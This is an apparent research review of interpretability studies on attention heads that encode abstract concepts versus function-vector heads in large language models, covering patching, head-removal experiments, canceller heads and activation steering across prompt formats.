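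The patching results also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt, because patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The scrambled antonym prompt keeps the same answers, "cold" and "small", so a head that encodes the typical vocabulary of the answers, one of the confounds discussed earlier, would produce much the same output on both prompts. It would have a high concept score and an AIE near zero, which is what Opiełka and colleagues observed. The low patching effects therefore make it more important to check whether concept heads encode the relation at all.

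AIE can also miss small but real contributions because it measures probability. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring differences between logits instead, because the same increase of 2 in a word's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) can add one percentage point or forty to the word's probability, depending on the starting point. In scrambled prompts, the right answer starts at a low probability, where gains look smallest. A head with short output vectors would also have little effect when patched, even if those vectors pointed in exactly the right direction.

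### Removing heads from 17 models

Pinier and colleagues ran the opposite kind of experiment, deleting heads while the model worked on intact prompts. In 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, they ranked all the heads by concept score, by patching effect and by brain score. They then set more and more head outputs to zero, in the order of each ranking. At each stage they measured accuracy on the same 200 English multiple-choice sequence items and compared it with the average accuracy after removing the same number of random heads. (To save computation, they estimated the patching effects from gradients. In Llama 3.1 70B, this picked 19 of the same top 20 heads as full patching.)

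The "excess loss" is the additional accuracy lost compared with random removal. Its highest values, averaged over the models, were:

| Heads removed in order of | Peak excess loss (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated elements | 11.2 | 15.5% |

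Removing the heads with the highest concept scores hurt performance more than removing random heads in all 17 models, averaged over the first 30% of heads removed. This suggests that the models use at least some of these heads. But the heads selected by patching clearly matter more, and removing far fewer of them is enough to make a model fail. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the top 125 of these lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options.

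Pinier and colleagues selected the function-vector heads using open-ended prompts, then removed them and tested the model on multiple-choice questions. The model relied on these heads for multiple choice too, even though their outputs in the verbal studies differed sharply between formats. A head can therefore serve the same function in both formats while its output varies.

Excess loss cannot exceed the accuracy that remains after random removal, and that accuracy falls as more heads are removed. The concept ranking peaked after more heads had been removed, when there was less accuracy left to lose, so the ratio of 42.6 to 20.7 is not a reliable measure of relative importance.

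A bigger problem is the number of heads. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B, 19.5% is about 1,000 heads, whereas Opiełka and colleagues' concept vector for that model uses five. The peak describes the top fifth of the ranking, so it is very weak evidence about the highest-scoring heads. The top fifth will also include many function-vector heads, especially if the two kinds of head are in the same layers.

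Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads damaged in-context learning more than removing random heads did. When they spared the induction heads that were also in the top 2% of function-vector heads, the damage fell to about the level of random removal in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still seriously damaged in-context learning. Pinier and colleagues report no such test for concept heads, so function-vector heads on the concept list could account for some, or even most, of the 20.7 points.

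Pinier and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the random controls, which match the number of heads removed but not the layers they came from. If the middle layers matter most for this task, heads chosen by any ranking that favours those layers will look important compared with heads drawn at random from the whole network. The random condition in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does match layers, removing as many heads from each layer as the main condition does.

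### Losing accuracy without losing the concept

A smaller experiment by Pinier and colleagues gives an idea of how much layers matter. "Repetition heads", which attend to the repeated elements of a sequence, tend to have higher concept scores, so they might supply the information that concept heads carry. To test this, Pinier and colleagues removed the 130 strongest repetition heads from Llama 3.1 70B and examined 73 high-scoring concept heads in layer 34 and beyond.

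The model's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, but the concept information remained. A classifier trained on the intact model's outputs still identified the pattern on every trial. This test could miss some damage, because eight well-separated clusters can move much closer together before a classifier makes a mistake. However, the correlation between the concept heads' dissimilarity matrices for multiple-choice and open-ended items also gave no sign of damage, rising slightly from 0.401 to 0.427.

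So the model can lose accuracy while its concept heads still carry the right pattern. This agrees with the 2025 finding that concept vectors can be correct when the answer is wrong. The experiment left nearly all of the concept heads in place, so it doesn't show that the model can do without this information.

Pinier and colleagues looked for random sets of heads whose removal would do about as much damage as removing the 130 repetition heads. They matched the layers and drew only from heads that favoured neither repeated elements nor the odd symbol out. Removing just 25 of these heads lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average, and lowered the probability of the right answer slightly more than removing the repetition heads did. Per head, the repetition heads therefore mattered much less than these other heads from the same layers. Yet in the 17-model experiment, which drew controls from all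 layers, removing heads selected for their attention to repetition appeared up to 11.2 points more harmful than removing random heads.

The two comparisons differ in more than layers, because the 25-head sets also excluded "novelty heads", which attend to the odd symbol out and seem to matter little for this task. But results for novelty heads suggest that layer does matter. Removing the top 800 of them from Llama 3.1 70B lowered performance by 8 points, while removing 130 novelty heads matched to the layers of the repetition heads lowered it by 15. The highest-scoring concept heads lie in much the same part of the network as those 130 heads. With controls matched by layer, their excess loss could be considerably smaller than 20.7 points and might disappear.

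### Heads that work against the right answer

The damage from removing a group of heads is a net effect, because some heads lower the probability of the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied this in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt showed four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is more than 7", and then asked for the label of a fifth pair. Wang selected heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples, and tested each one's direct effect. Those that supported the correct label are "writers", and those that suppressed it are "cancellers".

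On new prompts, removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type. Removing the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In one combination, removing the writers reduced the correct label's advantage in log-probability by 0.25, and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29. Removing both groups together barely changed this advantage, so a researcher testing only the combined group would have concluded that these heads were irrelevant.

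This complicates the comparison between concept heads and function-vector heads. AIE has a sign, so the patching ranking puts heads that help at the top and should put heads that suppress the right answer near the bottom. A concept score doesn't measure whether a head helps or hinders. A group chosen by concept score could therefore include heads with strong effects in both directions. Those effects would partly cancel when the group is removed, so the damage would understate the group's influence on the answer. This difference in selection may explain some of the gap between 20.7 and 42.6 points.

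A head's role can also change with the task. One group of cancellers from the number rules supported the correct answer on antonym prompts, where removing the group lowered the correct word's logit by 1.56. AIE averages over all the datasets, so a head that helps with antonyms and hinders plurals could have an AIE near zero. Computing AIE separately for each concept would reveal such heads.

It is unknown how common cancellers are among standard function-vector heads. Wang chose the candidates by a different measure from AIE, and the models were weak, answering only 55% to 61% of the two-choice questions correctly. But the pattern isn't limited to Pythia. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) sorts the heads of Llama 3 models into those that facilitate a task, interfere with it or are irrelevant to it.

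### Detection and execution, or a backup

Opiełka and colleagues propose two explanations for heads that encode a concept but have no patching effect. The first is that concept heads detect the task and function-vector heads carry it out. They compare this with earlier work on internal features, which found that some become active whenever a text mentions a capital city and others only right before the model names one. The second is that concept heads belong to a backup circuit, which runs alongside the main one and takes over if it fails. In support, they note that both kinds of head occupy similar layers and so may work in parallel.

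The layers are weak evidence. A head in layer 28 can easily pass information to one in layer 31, and a plot of layer averages would show both in the same place. The two explanations make clearer predictions about interventions:

| Experiment | Detection, then execution | Backup circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a concept head into a scrambled prompt | Little effect, if execution also needs intact examples | Part of the answer returns |
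| Remove concept heads only | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Remove function-vector heads, then concept heads as well | Little further loss | Large further loss |
| Remove concept heads and record the function-vector heads' outputs | Outputs change | Outputs stay the same |

The existing results cover the first two rows, and both favour detection. A backup is an OR arrangement, which patching is good at finding, but patching found no concept heads. If the concept heads were backups, removing them should have done little harm, but it did more harm than removing random heads in every model. The case is still far from strong, because the first result comes from verbal concepts, the second comes from sequence patterns, and the controls are uncertain. The backup explanation could also fit the patching result if backup heads produce only small outputs until other heads fail. The clean output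 that a researcher copies would then be too small to have an effect, but the heads could still have high concept scores because cosine similarity ignores the size of the output.

Research on how function vectors form narrows down how detection could work. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the last token attend to only the query and one example at a time, and recorded the function vector each time. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 in their main model, Gemma 2 2B. Function-vector heads therefore seem to get task information directly from the examples, so they would not need a concept head to supply it at the last token.

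Concept heads could still influence which examples the function-vector heads use. When a prompt mixed clear and ambiguous examples, Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads attended more to the clear ones, and that this preference grew when information could pass between examples. Attention depends on how well a vector computed at the last token matches a vector at each example. If concept heads helped to shape the last-token vector, removing them would make the function-vector heads less selective on an intact prompt. Patching them into a scrambled prompt would have no effect, because no example there illustrates the relation. This would explain both results, as well as Opiełka and colleagues' observation that adding a concept vector influences the answer only when the prompt already contains the concept, but none of these studies tests it.

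Another possibility is that concept heads affect the answer through their outputs at tokens before the last one. Pinier and colleagues set each head's output to zero at every token, whereas patching changes only the last one. Zeroing the heads could therefore have disrupted the exchange of information between examples, which patching at the last token cannot restore. Zeroing concept heads at only the last token would help show whether their effect comes from there or from earlier tokens. Researchers could test for a direct link from concept heads to function-vector heads with path patching, a variant described by Heimersheim and Nanda that changes one component's output only in the input to a chosen later component.

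## Steering a model with its highest-scoring heads

Researchers can also test concept heads by steering. They add the heads' combined output vector to the residual stream and measure how the model's answer changes. If the vector has the same effect regardless of which prompt format it came from, it could help control a model, even if the model itself makes little use of those heads.

### Building and adding the vector

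For their similarity matrices, Opiełka and colleagues computed a separate vector for every prompt. For steering, they needed one vector per concept and format. With English antonym lists, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the 50 English antonym prompts and record the selected heads' outputs at the last token.
2. Average each head's output over the 50 prompts.
3. Add up the averages of the top $K$ heads.
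4. Multiply the sum by a strength $\alpha$ and add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, at one chosen layer.

If $\bar a_j$ is the average output of the head ranked $j$, then

$$v = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \bar a_j, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

French lists and multiple-choice prompts each give another antonym vector. Function vectors are computed the same way, but from the heads with the largest patching effects. With $K = 5$ and $\alpha = 10$, the settings for Llama 3.1 70B, steering adds ten times the five heads' combined average output on antonym prompts, all at one layer, even if the heads are in different layers.

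### A prompt with two tasks

The test prompts show two tasks at once. A typical one has three pairs of English antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and then a new English word. Models usually continue with the more recent task and translate the word. The vector should tip them toward the antonym instead. For each concept, Opiełka and colleagues averaged the change in the right answer's probability over 100 such prompts:

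$$\Delta P = P_{\text{after}}(y) - P_{\text{before}}(y)$$

The test prompts are open-ended and the right answers are in English, so only the vector from English lists comes from a matching format.

In one example, Llama 3.1 70B continues the text after "salty". Without steering, it gives 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, at the layer where each kind of vector worked best in the matching format.

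| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English lists | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
| French lists | su +31, dou +27, frais +5 | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

The pieces "su" and "dou" probably begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from French lists therefore conveys the right relation in the wrong language, which counts as a failure under $\Delta P$ for "sweet". The vector from multiple-choice prompts makes the model start a multiple-choice answer, and measuring one token can't show whether an antonym would have followed the bracket.

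The concept vectors favoured the same three English antonyms in every case. Across all the concepts and models, their effects stayed positive more often than those of function vectors when the formats differed. But function vectors remained effective for some concepts in some models, and their bias toward French words was substantial only in the two larger models.

Function vectors from Spanish lists raised the probability of French answers almost as much as those from French lists did. The test prompts contain French but no Spanish, so these vectors seem to carry a general signal for a foreign language, while the prompt determines which one.

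### Measuring consistency

To compare a vector's effects across formats, Opiełka and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $q$ is the model's distribution over next tokens after steering with the English vector, and $p$ is the distribution after steering with the French or multiple-choice vector. The divergence is 0 if $p$ and $q$ are identical, and 0.51 if $p$ splits evenly between two words and $q$ gives them 90% and 10%.

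The divergence for each concept and kind of vector was an average over prompts and over the five layers where the English vector worked best. Concept vectors had lower divergences than function vectors in all four models, and the difference was larger for multiple choice than for French.

A low divergence can also mean that a vector does very little. A vector with no effect in any format would leave the model's distribution unchanged and score a perfect 0. Concept vectors generally have smaller effects than function vectors, which may explain part of their advantage. In the "salty" example, though, concept vectors changed the answer substantially in all three formats. Reporting how far each vector moves the model from its unsteered distribution would help show whether a low divergence reflects consistency or a weak effect.

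A single token can also account for most of the divergence. After steering with the multiple-choice function vector, the opening bracket has a probability of at least 53%. If the English vector gives it a probability of only 0.01%, the bracket alone adds about 4.5 to the divergence. The larger difference for multiple choice may therefore come mostly from brackets.

### The Spanish version

Every right answer in the main test is an English word, so a concept vector could succeed by encoding "English antonym" instead of "antonym". Opiełka and colleagues checked this with prompts that mix Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish to English. After "vivo" (alive), the right answer is "muerto" (dead). In this test, the vector from Spanish lists matches the prompts' format, and the English and multiple-choice vectors come from other formats.

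Both kinds of vector had weaker effects than in the original test, but concept vectors were again more consistent. Concept vectors from English lists steered the model toward the Spanish antonym, not an English one, which is good evidence that they don't simply promote English words. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the vector strengthens the task "give an antonym" while the prompt determines the language.

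A vector that merely suppressed translation could also explain the results in both versions of the test. Each prompt contains only two tasks, so suppressing translation would leave the antonym as the obvious answer, raising "sweet" in one version and "muerto" in the other. Researchers could test this by adding the concept vector for plurals to the antonym prompts. If "sweet" rose just as much, the antonym vector's effect would not depend on antonymy. Opiełka and colleagues do not describe such a control.

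Yang and colleagues ran a comparable control on their lexical task heads, whose outputs decode to words that describe the task. They copied the heads' average outputs into prompts that gave only a query, such as "Japan:". Outputs from prompts about capital cities helped the model answer with the capital, but those from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, did not have the same effect.

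### Weak effects without examples

In the matching format, function vectors usually have larger effects than concept vectors. The gap is much wider when the prompt has no examples at all. In their 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues added antonym vectors to such prompts and measured how well the model then did the task:

| Model | Concept vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | about 50% |
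| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% | 58% |

The concept vectors came from far fewer heads, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the 2026 study, both kinds of vector came from the same number of heads, and concept vectors still had minimal effects without examples.

Opiełka and colleagues propose that function vectors can start a task, whereas concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. The mixed prompts are also an easier test. In the "salty" example, raising the logit of "sweet" by 3.2 relative to that of "sa" would make the two equally likely. An antonym is much less likely after a bare word, so the same increase could leave it improbable. Measuring the change in logits on both kinds of prompt would show whether the vector has less effect without examples or the antonym just starts out less likely.

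### Why the multiple-choice results changed

In 2025, antonym vectors from multiple-choice prompts raised performance barely above the unsteered level, for both concept and function vectors. In the 2026 example, the concept vector from multiple-choice prompts raised "sweet" by 35 points. Several parts of the method changed between the two studies:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the mixed prompt | 10, in random order | 5, with the translations last |
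| Concepts used to choose the heads | 3 | 7 |
| Heads per concept vector, 70B model | 3 | 5 |
| Choice of layer | Best for English antonym vectors | Results reported across layers |
| Choice of strength | 10 for concept vectors, 1 for function vectors | Best average over all three formats |

The 2026 procedure makes a good multiple-choice result more likely, because vectors from that format helped determine the settings. The "salty" example also comes from antonyms, the one concept used for tuning.

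The 2026 comparison may have put function vectors at a disadvantage. The paper lists one strength per model, 10 or 15, for both kinds of vector, whereas function vectors had worked best at a strength of 1 in 2025. The values aren't directly comparable because the earlier vectors summed many more heads, but too high a strength could exaggerate side effects such as the opening bracket. Tuning the strength separately for each kind of vector would make the comparison fairer.

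Opiełka and colleagues suggested in 2025 that similarity between concept vectors explained their result. In their account, a similarity of 0.8 between English and French lists was enough for equal steering, but 0.7 between English lists and multiple choice was not. A much larger set of comparisons in Nadaf's *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) makes such a threshold doubtful. The paper tested function vectors on 4,032 pairs of prompt templates, covering 12 tasks and six models. Once the analysis accounted for which task a vector came from, cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variance in how well the vector transferred.

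The function vectors in that study also transferred well. For plurals, antonyms and past tense in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points when the template changed. Nadaf computed these vectors differently, by averaging the residual stream over prompts with examples and subtracting the average over prompts that used the same template without examples. The subtraction removes much of what the template contributes, which may explain some of the improvement.

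The templates were also less varied than the formats in the concept-vector studies. They included "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", but all asked for an open-ended answer and contained a word that named or described the task. The results therefore don't show that this recipe would still work if the prompts were switched to multiple choice. Nadaf also warns that a vector can have a positive effect on average while pushing some individual prompts in the wrong direction, and this applies to an average $\Delta P$ over 100 prompts too.

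### What a steering effect proves

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes the common view that consistent changes in a model's behaviour when it is steered along a direction are evidence that the corresponding representation causally influences that behaviour. This evidence is weaker when the added vector is much larger than any vector the model produces itself.

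Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured this for function vectors. They ran a model on prompts with scrambled examples and on the same prompts with correct ones. The difference between the two residual streams at the last token is the natural change that a steering vector might be expected to imitate. They tested one task in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model:

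| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 15 | 10 |
| Length of added vector relative to the median natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Share of the reference effect | 54% | 82% |

The baseline was the effect of replacing the residual stream with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. Replacing it at the chosen layer alone had less than 2% of that effect, and steering vectors scaled down to natural size had a similarly small effect. The successful vectors therefore did not work by recreating the model's usual state at that layer.

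These ratios may be unusually high because the vectors were inserted at layers 7 and 8. If most of the task information appears in later layers, the natural change at layers 7 and 8 will be small, and copying it will have little effect. Shih and colleagues also chose the two settings because their steering effects were strong, so the ratios are not typical of function vectors.

Nobody has published the equivalent ratio for concept vectors, but they too need amplification. For Qwen 2.5 72B, Opiełka and colleagues got the best results at the highest strength they tried, so a larger multiple might have worked better. These results show that the direction can change the answer when amplified, but not that the heads' ordinary outputs do so. The damage from removing concept heads is more relevant evidence for that.

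Large interventions may also be less specific. When Shih and colleagues added other structured vectors of the same length, the Llama model responded selectively to the task's own vector, but the Qwen model responded to several of them. Testing the wrong concept's vector would therefore be especially useful for the two Qwen models in the concept-vector study. Strong interventions can also damage the output. When Yang and colleagues amplified heads associated with Python while a model was writing JavaScript, the model switched to Python 90% of the time at a moderate strength but repeated the word "Python" at a higher one.

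Shih and colleagues also report an intervention that supports a stronger conclusion. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write down each intermediate state. They then changed the internal value of one written state without changing the text. If the model computes from that value, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When they changed the move, the result changed accordingly.

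The Spanish test partly addresses this, because the same English-derived concept vector leads to different words depending on the prompt. A fuller test would also vary the query and the competing task, and check whether the model applies the antonym relation each time.

### Vectors from instructions

All these concept vectors come from prompts with worked examples, but people often give a model only instructions. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) built function vectors from short written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, adding these vectors to prompts with neither instructions nor examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

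The two ways of prompting mostly selected different heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, only four of the top 20 heads for instructions were also in the top 20 for examples. Random selection would give an overlap of about 0.4 heads, so the two sets are related.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which might mean that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector. Davidson and colleagues conclude from their results that monitoring could be difficult, since a detector for a task may need to recognise different internal representations depending on how the user presents the task.

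Yang and colleagues' work on lexical task heads shows that models can share some task information between instructions and examples. The heads' average outputs on instruction prompts and on example prompts had similar effects when copied into a prompt with only a query. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

It is unknown which of these patterns concept heads follow. Researchers could add instructions as a fourth format and check whether the same heads still score highly. They could also replace the antonym examples in the mixed prompt with the instruction "Give the opposite". If a concept vector from worked examples still made the model more likely to give antonyms, it would be strengthening a task that the prompt had described without examples.
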